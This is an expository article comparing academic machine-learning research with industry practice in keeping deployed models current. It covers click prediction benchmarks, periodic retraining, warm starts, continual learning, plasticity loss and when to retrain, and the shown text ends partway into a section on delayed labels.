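# Academic Machine-Learning Research and Industry Needs: Periodic Retraining, Continual Learning and Other Gaps

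## Machine learning in papers and in products

Machine learning is a way of making software whose behavior comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Researchers at universities and companies publish new methods in papers, mostly at large yearly conferences, and companies use such methods in search engines, shops, banks and chat assistants. The two groups share a vocabulary and often the same people, but they tend to work on different versions of a problem. The clearest case is keeping a model up to date. Companies mostly train a replacement from time to time on fresh data. The research field of continual learning looks for ways to update one model as data streams in, and much of the work in that field assumes that the old data are gone.

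Click prediction makes a convenient example, because both sides work on it. An online shop shows a list of products and wants to know how likely this shopper is to click on each one. The inputs describe the shopper (age, city, past purchases), the product (brand, category, price) and the moment (weekday, hour, position on the page). The model turns them into a single number between 0 and 1 through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training means adjusting the weights until the predictions fit recorded outcomes. Write y = 1 if the shopper clicked and y = 0 if not, and ŷ for the predicted probability. The usual measure of error over N examples is the log loss:

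L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ]

*On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), which describes the click model behind Google's search ads, gives an example in which someone searches for yarn and the model predicts a 15.3% chance of a click on one shop's ad. This example adds about 0.17 to the total loss if the person does not click, and about 1.88 if they do. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves it a little in that direction. Google's model has billions of weights and more than a hundred billion training examples.

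### A click model in a paper

*Open Benchmarking for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) documents in unusual detail the version of this task used in research papers. A benchmark is a fixed set of data or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. The paper uses two public click logs from advertising companies. The Criteo log has 46 million rows from one week, and the Avazu log has 40 million rows from ten days.

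Zhu and colleagues shuffled the rows of each log and split them 8:1:1 into training, tuning and test sets. They used the tuning set to choose settings that have to be fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) or the number of layers in the network. They trained each model about 73 times on average to find settings that suited it. They used the test set only at the end, to calculate the test score.

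The AUC, reported alongside the log loss, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked example above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. In click prediction, a gain of 0.1 percentage points already counts as useful.

A score is hard to interpret alone, so researchers compare it with a baseline, which is an existing or simple method. The simplest baseline here is logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs. On the Criteo log, it scored 79.34%, a plain neural network scored 81.40%, and the best of the 24 models scored 81.48%. The gap between the plain network and the best model was larger on the Avazu log, where they scored 79.28% and 79.92%. After tuning every model, Zhu and colleagues found smaller differences among the leading models than they had expected.

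The paper version ends there. Anyone can download the same rows next year and get a comparable result, which is a benchmark's main strength. But the rows never change, every row already has its final label, and no shopper ever encounters the predictions.

### The same task in a product

In an online shop, new data keeps arriving while engineers work on a model, and some of the labels arrive late. *Query- and Candidate-Aware Long User Sequence Modeling for Sponsored Product Ranking* (Xie, Kolbin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the online furniture retailer Wayfair that predicts clicks and orders for paid product listings. Clicks happen within moments, but orders take longer. One of Wayfair's scores concerns orders within seven days, so the outcome of a page view isn't final until a week later. This wait between making a prediction and learning whether it was right is called label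 delay. *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction* (Pak, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the Korean retailer Coupang, where a purchase completed tomorrow has to be credited to a search made today. *TWICE* (2026) covers the advertising system of the video company Kwai, where people may click now and buy days or weeks later. If engineers count every missing purchase as a "no", the model will underestimate how often recent shoppers buy.

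A model in a product also has to respond in time. A Wayfair customer's history over the past year can contain about a thousand actions, but the model uses at most 200 of them: the 100 most recent, 50 that resemble the product in question and 50 that fit the search. Xie and colleagues present this division as one that fits the serving limits, not as the best possible one. The new model still takes about 12% longer to respond than the old one.

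*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in an ad-bidding system that handles about 100,000 requests a second. The team's most accurate model read each user's history without compressing it, but would have cost too much to run live. The version they released keeps about 72% of that model's advantage over the old system and needs 15% more graphics processors (GPUs) than the old system did.

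Companies run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version, before releasing a model, because a score on recorded data (an offline metric) is not enough to decide. In Wayfair's five-week test, clicks per listing shown rose 6.0%, orders per listing shown rose 11.5%, and total ad spending rose 0.8%. The bidding company trains its model on clicks but decides whether to release it based on the monetary value of the sales that advertisers get for the same budget. In a seven-day test, that value rose 4.65% and clicks rose 2.96%.

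Ranking scores do not measure some product requirements, such as accurate probabilities and reproducibility. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, since the order of the examples stays the same, but it would badly distort prices in an ad auction, which depend on the probabilities themselves. Anil and colleagues report that two training runs of the same deep network on the same data can produce individual predictions that differ by as much as 20%, so an experimental model's gain may vanish when engineers retrain it for release.

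*Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Amazon, points out that the checks a team makes on launch day lose their validity as the data change. It therefore proposes a self-maintaining system that monitors both the incoming data and the predictions, matches late labels to their examples, and keeps old models so that a team can go back to one. Such monitoring is meant to detect drift, a change over time in the data a model receives, such as more visitors from a new country. A change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs is called concept drift. For example, shoppers who ignored face masks in 2019 wanted them in 2020.

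Ploshkin and colleagues measured staleness, the loss in quality that builds up because a model learned from older data. They froze the weights of their new model but kept feeding it up-to-date user histories. Its lead over the production system, which had been 0.81%, still shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each extra day between the end of the training data and the day of use. They measured gaps of four days at most, but if the decline continued at that rate, the lead would disappear in a little over two weeks.

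### Ways to replace or update it

The standard remedy is periodic retraining, in which engineers train a replacement model on an updated dataset at fixed intervals. Retraining from scratch starts from random weights and uses all the chosen data, old and new. A warm start begins from the weights of an earlier model, which saves computing. At Coupang, training a larger model on more data from scratch would have taken 264% more time than training its predecessor. Starting from an existing base model cut the increase to 36%, with a negligible effect on quality.

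Continual learning means updating one model on a stream of data so that it learns new things and keeps what it still needs. The term also refers to the research field that studies how to do this. Training on new data alone can overwrite what the model learned before. If a shop trained its model only on December data, the model would fit people buying gifts, and its predictions for garden furniture might be poor by spring. A large loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. The simplest defense is replay, which mixes stored old examples with the new ones during the update.

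In practice, periodic retraining and continual learning overlap. Ploshkin and colleagues update their live model every day on the last three days of outcomes, which is periodic retraining from a warm start but could also be called continual learning. Google's click model goes further and processes each example once, in chronological order, as it arrives. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) are therefore too broad, at least for advertising, when they write in *Continual Learning* that current industry practice is to retrain from scratch on all past and new data. Their statement does fit the advice of Diethe and colleagues, who found that in nearly all practical cases simply retraining is easier to implement than cleverer ways of adapting to drift.

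### What each side holds fixed

Verwimp and colleagues offer a useful way to compare such settings, by asking which limits are hard and what people try to improve within them.

| | A typical paper | A product |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The dataset, the split and the scoring rule | Response time, budget, reliability and available staff |
| Free to vary | The method, and often the computing and tuning effort | The data, the method and the date of the next update |
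| Optimized | Accuracy on the test part | A business measure on live users, such as orders |
| Finished when | The new method beats the baselines | Never, since another version will follow |

Judging methods by the right-hand column changes which ones look good. When Google's engineers doubled the number of layers in their network, accuracy rose 0.13%, but training costs rose 36% and serving costs 10%. Adding a second training objective, which rewards putting clicked ads above unclicked ones, raised accuracy 0.81% and training costs only about 1%. Both changes would count as gains on a leaderboard. Anil and colleagues also rejected techniques that do improve accuracy, as the literature reports, such as averaging the predictions of many models, because the improvement was not worth the expense. Staff time matters too, because dozens of engineers may be working on one such model at once, and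 a complicated addition slows down all later work.

### Not two camps

These differences do not divide people neatly into academics and practitioners, because published research has the habits of the paper version whoever the employer is. Zhu and colleagues, whose study served above as the paper version, came from Huawei and two Chinese universities. The continual-learning researchers working with Verwimp include staff of Toyota, Naver and Google DeepMind. Castro, who holds posts at both Google DeepMind and the Université de Montréal, warns in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) that such research risks overfitting to academic benchmarks. The big conferences have tracks for applied and industrial work, but even there, according to *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), authors still tend to rely exclusively on standard datasets for their evidence.

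Companies differ even more widely. A large shopping or advertising platform collects labels as a by-product of its business, since every page view ends in a click or no click, and tiny gains in accuracy can earn enough to pay for a large team. Most firms are very different. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. Its loan model may be small enough to train in an afternoon, and the two or three people who look after it probably have other duties. A retraining run therefore costs the bank very little, and staff time is the main constraint.

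A frontier laboratory, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has nearly the opposite problem. Verwimp and colleagues cite a 2021 model that took more than 10,000 GPU-days to train, and frontier models now take far more, so no laboratory retrains one from scratch every week. There is also no click to show whether a long answer was correct. A method that is valuable to the bank can therefore be useless to such a laboratory, or the reverse.

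*Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (Raffel, 2026) defends university work on the grounds that most researchers and practitioners operate at fairly small scale, so a method that reliably helps there helps many people whether or not it helps at the frontier. Raffel also rejects the premise that research has to be useful to companies, and has run projects meant to let scattered communities build strong models without them. Rejecting that premise seems right, and it means that a mismatch with industrial needs is a fault only where authors offer their method as an answer to a practical problem, as many do.

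### Three claims

The complaint itself is common enough. Anil and colleagues say that theoretical and benchmark improvements "rarely transfer directly" to applications like theirs. It breaks down into three claims:

- Papers simplify the problem. Their authors assume conditions that few users face, for instance that every label is available at once or that yesterday's data have disappeared.
- Papers simplify the experiment. A random split, a single score or a carelessly tuned baseline can make a method look better than it will prove in use.
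- Papers complicate the method. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) describes a "complexity premium", by which reviewers take elaborate models and theory for depth and undervalue simple baselines.

A paper needs separate evidence that its problem is realistic and that its experiment is sound, because a team can test a realistic problem badly or run a careful experiment on a problem that nobody has. Simplifying the problem is acceptable as long as it doesn't change how the methods rank. For example, a fixed log of past data is adequate for choosing a method if the one that performs best on the log also performs best in the product.

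## How companies keep deployed models current

Companies keep a model current by repeating a loop. They collect records, wait for the outcomes, choose which records to learn from, train a candidate, compare it with the model in use, release it, and return to the old model if something breaks. Training is a smaller part of this loop than the research literature might suggest. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) studied 3,000 automated versions of this loop at Google and found that training used less than a third of the computing. Checking data and models used about 35%, and importing data used another 22%.

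### The update loop

Meta keeps one deployed model current in a fairly simple way, with a pipeline that retrains it every night. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAP, the system that uses this model. LEAP predicts how fast each training job would run on each of the more than 20 types of hardware that Meta's engineers use for training. A job that is cheap to run on one type may be expensive on another, so a scheduler can use the predictions to send each job where it costs least.

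The loop starts with logs. For LEAP, each record holds a job's settings, the hardware it ran on and the speed it reached. Mistakes at this step are easy to miss because a model with slightly wrong inputs still returns a plausible number. They often arise when different programs prepare the inputs for training and for live use. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes how LinkedIn engineers found numerous bugs by scoring the same sessions with both programs and comparing the results. LEAP avoids the problem by using the same code for training and live use.

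Logs can also contain information that the live model won't have. A LinkedIn member who lingers on one post is more likely to linger on others during the same visit. In training, the model could use the logged response to one post to predict the response to another, but in live use neither response has happened yet. LinkedIn's engineers solved this by shuffling the posts within each visit.

The next delay is the wait for labels, which varies by system. LEAP gets its label as soon as a job has run. A company whose labels take a long time to arrive has to choose between older data with complete labels and newer data in which some labels are still wrong.

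The team also has to choose a data window, the period the training examples come from. LEAP uses the latest 30 days, or about 750,000 job attempts. A longer window captures more rare cases but also includes conditions that no longer hold. On one day, the 560 least common kinds of model at Meta averaged only about ten job attempts each, so a window of a day or two would contain few examples of them. The pipeline counts the 30 days back from the date of each run. With a fixed start date, it would eventually look for records that Meta had already deleted, and the run would find no data.

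Training can fail. At LinkedIn, some changes to the network reduced its AUC to 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Retraining also can't teach a model about things that haven't happened yet. When Askari and colleagues removed all records of one hardware type from the training data, accuracy on that type fell by 37 percentage points. A new type therefore has to run real jobs before LEAP can rank it reliably, and the next nightly training run includes those jobs.

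The candidate then needs a test on data it hasn't seen. LEAP's test uses the day after the training window and counts a prediction as correct if it falls within 20% of the measured speed. Over 30 nights, the median accuracy was 77.0%, with a range of 73.5% to 80.6%. An earlier internal test used examples from inside the training window and overstated accuracy by more than 20 points. Because accuracy varies so much from night to night, the team now compares models only on the same day and treats a difference of one or two points as inconclusive.

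About half of the Google pipelines included automatic checks that stop a release if the data contain errors or the model scores too low. Only one retraining in four led to a release. According to Xin and colleagues, the new model may be no better than the old one, it may fail a check, or the release system may limit how often models change. They count most of the other runs as waste, and estimate that predicting which runs would go unused could save half of the wasted computing without delaying any releases. But some of this waste comes with having checks at all, because a useful check will sometimes stop a release.

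Meta releases a new model mostly by changing a pointer, a small record of which model file the rest of the system should load. Each training run writes a new numbered file that nobody alters afterwards, and the pointer then moves to it. Engineers can turn LEAP's rankings on or off for one kind of job at a time, which limits the damage from a mistake. If the model fails to load, LEAP returns an empty ranking and the scheduler places the job as it would without LEAP.

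### Why separate versions help

A model from a single training run is easy to test because its weights stay the same throughout the test, whereas a model that keeps learning while in use will have changed by the time the test ends. Models from single training runs are also easy to roll back. If users complain about a new version, the team can restore the previous one and look for the fault afterwards.

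Retraining from scratch also makes bad data easier to remove. Suppose a bug records every click twice on one day. A team that retrains from scratch can delete that day's data and retrain. If each day's model starts from the previous day's weights, every later model may inherit the error, so the team has to go back to a copy of the model from before the bug and repeat all the updates since. It can do this only if it has kept the copies and the data.

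When the old version keeps serving until the new one has finished training and passed its tests, users also avoid the worst of the accuracy loss that can occur during an update. In *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Harun and Kanan (2023) took an image model trained on 1,000 classes and trained it on 365 more in five sessions, using a mixture of old and new images. Accuracy on the old classes fell sharply when a session began, then recovered slowly and incompletely. They call this temporary fall the stability gap.

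### Four ways to train the replacement

To retrain a model, a team can start from random weights or from the previous model, and it can use old data, new data or both. Four of these combinations are common enough to compare. "All data" often means everything in the chosen time window.

| Regime | Starting weights | Training data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Random | All, old and new | Repeats work already done |
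| Warm start on all data | Previous model | All, old and new | May do worse on unseen examples |
| Warm start on new data | Previous model | New only | Catastrophic forgetting |
| Warm start with replay | Previous model | New, mixed with stored old data | The team must choose the mixture |

Peleška and Šír (2026) compared all four in *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*. Relational deep learning applies neural networks to databases made of linked tables, such as customers, orders and products. It treats each row as a point in a network, so engineers don't have to combine the tables into one first. The comparison covered 12 prediction tasks from four databases, with records of online ads, Formula 1 races, a question-and-answer site and clinical trials. Peleška and Šír moved forward through each database in steps, updated the models at every step, and tested them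 on later data. In the replay regime, half of the training batches came from the newest data.

The table below shows five of the tasks, and its last row covers all 12. Lower error is better for the two tasks that predict a number, and higher AUC is better for the others.

| Task | From scratch | Warm start, all data | Warm start, new data | Warm start, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes a post will get (error) | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
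| Whether a user earns a badge (AUC) | 88.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Whether a driver fails to finish (AUC) | 81.4% | 76.3% | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| A driver's finishing position (error) | 3.11 | 3.26 | 3.41 | 3.28 |
| Whether a trial succeeds (AUC) | 65.7% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Better / equal / worse than from scratch | – | 7 / 0 / 5 | 8 / 1 / 3 | 5 / 2 / 5 |

Peleška and Šír conclude that their warm-started models consistently matched or beat training from scratch. This slightly overstates their results, since even the best regime lost on three tasks and many of the differences are small. More surprisingly, training on new data alone did best of the three regimes and replay did worst. One likely reason is that the tests used only later data, so forgetting old information lowered scores only if that information was still useful.

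There is less evidence on training time. The study does not report total times for the regimes, and every update had the same limits of 2,000 training steps and two hours. But after only 100 steps, warm-started models were often as good as or better than a model trained from scratch for the full run, which suggests that a company could stop training them much earlier.

The limit of 2,000 steps also affects the accuracy results. At 128 examples per step, a model starting from scratch trained on 256,000 examples, less than a tenth of the badge task's roughly 3.4 million, while a warm-started model had also learned from many earlier updates. The comparison is fair for a company with a fixed budget for each update, but it doesn't show that a model trained from scratch on all the examples would be less accurate than a warm-started one.

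### When a fresh start works better

Warm starts can also reduce accuracy on new data, a weakness less obvious than forgetting. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an 18-layer network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Once the network had fitted that half, they continued training it on the full set. They trained a second network on the full set from random weights. Both fitted the training images about equally well, but on unseen images the fresh network scored 56.2% and the warm-started one 51.7%. With a different training algorithm, the scores were 78.0% and 74.4%.

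The warm-started network had learned something that generalized less well to new examples. Drift can't explain the gap, because Ash and Adams had divided the images at random, and neither can forgetting, because the old images were still in the training set. Warm-starting hardly hurt logistic regression, the simple weighted sum from the previous section, so a bank that uses that kind of model can warm-start it with little risk.

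Changing the learning rate or the number of examples per step could close the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch. Their final weights also bore little relation to their starting weights, so the runs had in effect discarded the earlier training.

Ash and Adams suggest that the trouble lies in the balance between old and new examples. A network that already fits the old images makes almost no errors on them, so they barely move its weights, and the new images dominate the start of the second phase. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes each weight θ before the update:

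θ(new start) = λ · θ(previous model) + a little random noise, with λ between 0 and 1

Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, so old examples produce sizeable corrections again. The network keeps much of what it has learned because its preferred answer to each example mostly stays the same. With λ = 1 and no noise, the method would be an ordinary warm start, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes training from scratch. In a test that added 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of fresh starts and trained much faster. The experiments did not use altered copies of the images or a changing learning rate, both common in image training, so the size of the original gap may not carry over to other set-ups.

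Later researchers treated this result as part of a wider problem called loss of plasticity, in which training on earlier data makes a network worse at learning from new data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of it. The network may become unable to fit the new training data, or it may fit them but still do badly on unseen examples, as in the warm-start experiments. Fixing one does not necessarily fix the other, and *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) points out that many proposed remedies only keep the network able to fit its training data.

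Plasticity loss doesn't seem to have a single cause. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports several independent mechanisms, and fixing only one does not always help. Combining two ordinary techniques worked well on artificial tasks and Atari games: layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical account in which training can get stuck in a restricted set of weights that ordinary updates cannot leave. In this account, some of the tendencies that help a network generalize on fixed data, such as compressing what it has learned into fewer dimensions, also make it more likely to get stuck. If that is right, a network tuned for a fixed benchmark could be a poor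 one to keep updating.

*FIRE* (2026) surveys earlier work and describes partial resets in the style of shrink and perturb as one of several families of remedies. Another option is to raise the learning rate again before an update, which can restore some of the learning that normally happens early in training.

The risk of plasticity loss depends on how abruptly a company's data change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that the loss is less of an issue when the change is gradual, and shoppers' behavior usually changes little from one day to the next. Click models trained on each example only once also have less opportunity to fit old data perfectly. This may be why Coupang's warm start had a negligible effect on quality. The same may not hold for a model trained with many passes over a small dataset.

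### How companies combine the regimes

LEAP is close to pure retraining from scratch. The food-delivery company Grubhub was an early example of the opposite, with a neural network that kept its weights and trained only on new data. In *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub*, Egg (2021) explains that a model retrained every day on the last 30 days of data repeats most of its work, because 29 of those days were already in the previous run. Egg notes that decision trees, which make up LEAP's model, can't be updated by training only on new data.

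The change reportedly cut training costs by a factor of up to 45 compared with the old batch retraining. In a test on 80 days of data, the model that kept its weights did at least as well as the one retrained from scratch each day. Egg also reports 20% more purchases, and attributes them to a faster response to drift. But daily retraining had already produced roughly the same gain over a model that was never updated, so training on new data alone probably helped mainly by saving money. The amount saved depends on scale. A typical retraining job at Grubhub cost about $1,080 a month, so a company with only one such model would save less than it spends on a few days of an engineer's time.

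Harun and Kanan add that Grubhub could tolerate forgetting, and even benefited from it, because its customers' tastes changed quickly. They argue that forgetting would be unacceptable in many other industries. In fraud detection, for example, fraudsters could reuse last year's tricks against a model that had forgotten them.

LinkedIn's engineers tried to keep the savings and limit the forgetting. In *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021), they compared updates on new data with daily retraining from scratch on 30 days of data, for a model that finds related videos. The updates cut training time drastically and lowered the AUC by only 0.6%. *LiRank* (2024) describes a more elaborate scheme for ranking posts and ads, which draws on two earlier models: the last one trained from scratch (w₀) and the most recent update (w₍ₜ₋₁₎). Training starts from a weighted average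 of the two:

w(start) = α · w₀ + (1 − α) · w₍ₜ₋₁₎

A penalty then applies when the new weights move far from either model, and it is larger for weights that mattered more to the earlier predictions. A larger α keeps the model closer to w₀, so a long series of small updates can't move it too far away.

LinkedIn trained its model for ranking posts from scratch on 21 days of data, then updated it six times, each time with one more day of data. Each update took 96% less time than the first run, roughly as expected from using a twenty-first of the data. Estimated likes, comments and reposts rose by 1.02% compared with the original model. That model had not seen the later days, so fresher data could account for the gain. The test doesn't show that updating works better than retraining from scratch on the same days.

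The company's 2026 feed model is updated daily by calculating errors only on new interactions, but it still receives each member's full history as input. Old behavior can therefore influence a prediction, though the model no longer trains to predict that behavior. The daily updates need 8 GPUs, while training from scratch needs 16.

*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Netflix model with about 200 million weights that composes a viewer's whole homepage, row by row. Retraining it from scratch every day would cost too much, so Netflix periodically trains it on a long span of history and updates it daily in between. Each update starts from the previous day's weights and mixes the latest day's data with a sample of older data to prevent forgetting.

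The model has no learned representation for new films and series. To handle them, Netflix trains the model with a generic "unknown title" symbol in place of a small share of known titles, then gives each new title that symbol's representation as a starting point. In a live test, the system raised Netflix's main measure of engagement by 0.24% compared with the old homepage system, one of the largest gains from an algorithm there in recent years. Because the test compared two entire systems, it can't show how much the update schedule contributed.

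At Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, even updating a model on new data alone was too slow. *TBGRecall* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that picks a few thousand candidate products for other models to rank. Training it on one day's new data could take up to five days on 128 processors, so it would have fallen further behind every day. The team divided all users at random into ten groups. Each update trains on one group's last ten days of data, and the next update moves on to the next group, so ten updates cover every group and leave no data unused.

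Liang and colleagues measured the share of relevant products that appeared among the model's 4,000 candidates. The share was 23.76% with ordinary training, which reached users ten days late. Daily training on all users raised it to 29.76% but needed 1,280 processors for 16 hours. The rotation reached 29.45% with 128 processors in 11 hours, about a fourteenth of the processor time. At any moment, the model has been trained on the latest day's data for only a tenth of users. With half a billion users, that tenth is still a good sample of what people currently want, but a small shop could not count on a tenth of its users being enough.

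A team decides separately which weights to start from, how much old data to include, which users to cover and how often to restart from scratch. The choice of starting weights is a matter of degree, as λ and α show. Calling a system either periodic retraining or continual learning hides these important decisions. A researcher who compares a new method only with full retraining, or only with naive training on new data, therefore leaves out most of what companies do.

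## Choosing when to retrain

Retraining too often wastes money on computing and checks, but users are left with a stale model if the company waits too long. A company that can roughly estimate both costs can work out a sensible interval with a short calculation.

### A simple cost model

Suppose each retrain costs R, counting computing, checks and staff time. Suppose also that staleness costs nothing on the day of training and then grows by a for each day since, so that a model trained t days ago loses the company a × t that day. A company that retrains every T days pays R once per cycle, or R/T a day. The daily cost of staleness climbs from 0 to aT over the cycle and so averages aT/2. The total is:

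average daily cost = R/T + aT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −R/T² + a/2, equals zero, which gives:

best T = √(2R/a)

With invented values of R = $200 and a = $4, the best interval is √(400/4) = 10 days, and the average cost is $40 a day, half for retraining and half for staleness. Daily retraining would cost $202 a day, and retraining every 30 days about $67. A team that misjudged the value of a by a factor of four in either direction would retrain every 5 or 20 days. Both intervals cost $50 a day, only a quarter more than the minimum.

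If R falls to $50, the best interval halves to 5 days and the average cost halves to $20. A warm start that makes training cheaper can therefore make it worthwhile to retrain more often.

If checks and approval delay deployment by L days, every model is L days older throughout its use. This adds aL to the daily cost, or $20 for a delay of five days. The delay doesn't change the best interval, because it adds the same amount whatever T is. But removing those five days would save as much as the company spends on retraining.

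A team can estimate *a* by scoring its older models on recent data, much as the ad-bidding team did. In some businesses *a* is close to zero. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten sales-forecasting models on 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from 46 retailers, with retraining intervals from a week to a year. The accuracy of single-number forecasts hardly changed on the Walmart data, and it often improved with less frequent retraining on the 46-retailer data. Moving from weekly to monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75%, although the savings for neural networks on the Walmart data leveled off at about 50%.

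Retraining less often worked less well for forecasts of the range of likely sales, which retailers need to decide how much spare stock to hold. On the Walmart data, these forecasts became up to 5–6% worse as the interval between retrainings grew. Zanotti also notes that demand was stable in both datasets. The models take recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts can follow ordinary ups and downs even while the weights stay fixed.

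The formula fails when staleness doesn't grow steadily. After a sudden change, a model that was fine for months may become poor overnight, and no average value of *a* describes that. With seasonal drift, a model's age is a bad guide to its quality, because a model from last December may suit this December better than one from this October.

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) gives an example of sudden drift from Airbnb. The company had a six-month schedule for retraining a model of how far ahead guests book. On January 26, 2024, a change in payment policy moved bookings closer to the date of stay. The next scheduled retrain was 22 weeks away. A trigger based on monitoring data would have fired after six weeks, though it would also have fired once in the previous year, when there was no visible shock.

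*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) adds two further exceptions. A system that updates on almost every batch of data has to choose only how much to learn from each observation, not when to retrain. And some organizations cannot estimate what bad predictions cost them, because the effects are spread too widely or people disagree about them.

### Schedules, thresholds and drift detectors

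With a fixed schedule, a team retrains its model every T days whatever happens. The team doesn't need labels to know when to retrain, and staff know when the work will come. With an error threshold, the team retrains when the error rate over recent predictions passes a set limit. This method can respond to a sudden change, but only once labels arrive, and somebody has to choose the limit.

A drift detector uses a statistical test instead of a fixed limit. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is one of the best known. It keeps a window of recent errors, splits it into an older and a newer part, and checks whether their average error rates differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, it reports drift. In its basic form, the difference has to exceed:

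ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of predictions in the two parts, n is their sum, and a smaller δ means fewer false alarms. With 250 predictions in each part and δ = 0.002, the error rate has to change by about 24 percentage points to be detected. A longer window can detect smaller changes but takes longer to fill.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares these three rules with never retraining, in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run feeds a stream of examples to a logistic regression model. Synthetic streams contain 10,000 examples each, and two real datasets supply streams of 50,000 each: LUFlow, where the task is to detect malicious network traffic, and LendingClub, where it is to predict loan defaults. From the midpoint of each stream on, the relation between inputs and labels changes. Under abrupt drift it changes at once, under gradual drift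 it changes over a transition period (1,000 examples in the synthetic streams), and under recurring drift it switches back and forth.

Every rule had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains per stream. A new model went live 11, 105 or 520 examples after the decision to retrain, and additional synthetic runs used delays of 3 and 2,050 examples. Until then, the old model kept serving and no other retrain could start. Dasari ran everything twice, once with the model frozen between retrains and once with a small update after every example.

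The table shows accuracy after the start of the drift for frozen models on the synthetic data.

| Rule | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly beat both triggers under abrupt and gradual drift, but both triggers did better under recurring drift. In the recurring case, the synthetic streams switched every 1,000 examples, so a schedule could match the switches only by luck, while a trigger tended to fire soon after each one. However, the error threshold's lead of about four points under recurring drift was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.14). On the loan data, the schedule led under all three kinds of drift, and on the network data it led ADWIN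 by 27 points under abrupt drift.

The schedule, which ignores drift, beat the two rules that look for it mainly because of when each rule used its budget of retrains. The schedule spread its retrains evenly over the stream, so about half were left when the drift began. The error threshold had used 66–77% of its budget by then. Dasari had set the limit at 27% errors over the last 200 predictions, when the normal error rate was about 24%. Over 200 predictions, chance alone moves the error rate by about three points in either direction, so a model performing normally would often have crossed the limit.

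Under abrupt drift, the threshold rule's accuracy rose from 49.3% with an 11-example delay to 71.7% with a 520-example delay, about level with the schedule. False alarms could not start another retrain while one was under way, so a longer delay left more of the retraining budget unspent. A looser limit, or a rule that held some retrains in reserve, might therefore have done as well as the schedule even with a short delay.

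ADWIN had the opposite problem and left most of its budget unused under gradual drift. A frozen model's error rate rose by roughly 26 points over the 1,000 examples of the transition, so the error rates in the two halves of a 500-example window, the size Dasari used, differed by only six or seven points.

Delays can also disrupt a schedule. If a company plans 20 retrains over 10,000 examples, one is due every 500 examples. If each retrain takes 520 examples to go live, it is still in progress when the next is due, so the company misses every other retrain and gets ten instead of 20. To keep to the schedule, the time from decision to release has to be shorter than the interval between retrains.

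When models were updated after every example, the choice of retraining rule made no practical difference. On the synthetic data, models scored between 77.1% and 77.4% under all three rules and when never retrained. Dasari counted a difference as practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points and was large compared with the variation between runs. None of the 54 comparisons met both criteria, compared with 44 of 54 for frozen models. Dasari concludes that teams should set up updates after every example if they can, and otherwise retrain on a schedule.

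The first half of this advice may not apply to larger models. Ash and Adams found that a warm start hardly harms logistic regression, a linear model, but can harm a deep network. The simulations also provide each label right after the prediction, but a bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, so it cannot update its model after every loan. Each real dataset also supplied only three stream configurations, too few for reliable significance tests.

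### Labels and releases that come late

In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a system that helps staff at the bank BGL BNP Paribas decide whether to accept or refuse transactions. Labels typically take 10 days to arrive, and a new model needs another 28 days of checks before release. The bank's security rules forbid feeding live data to a model without manual checks, so the model cannot be updated after every example.

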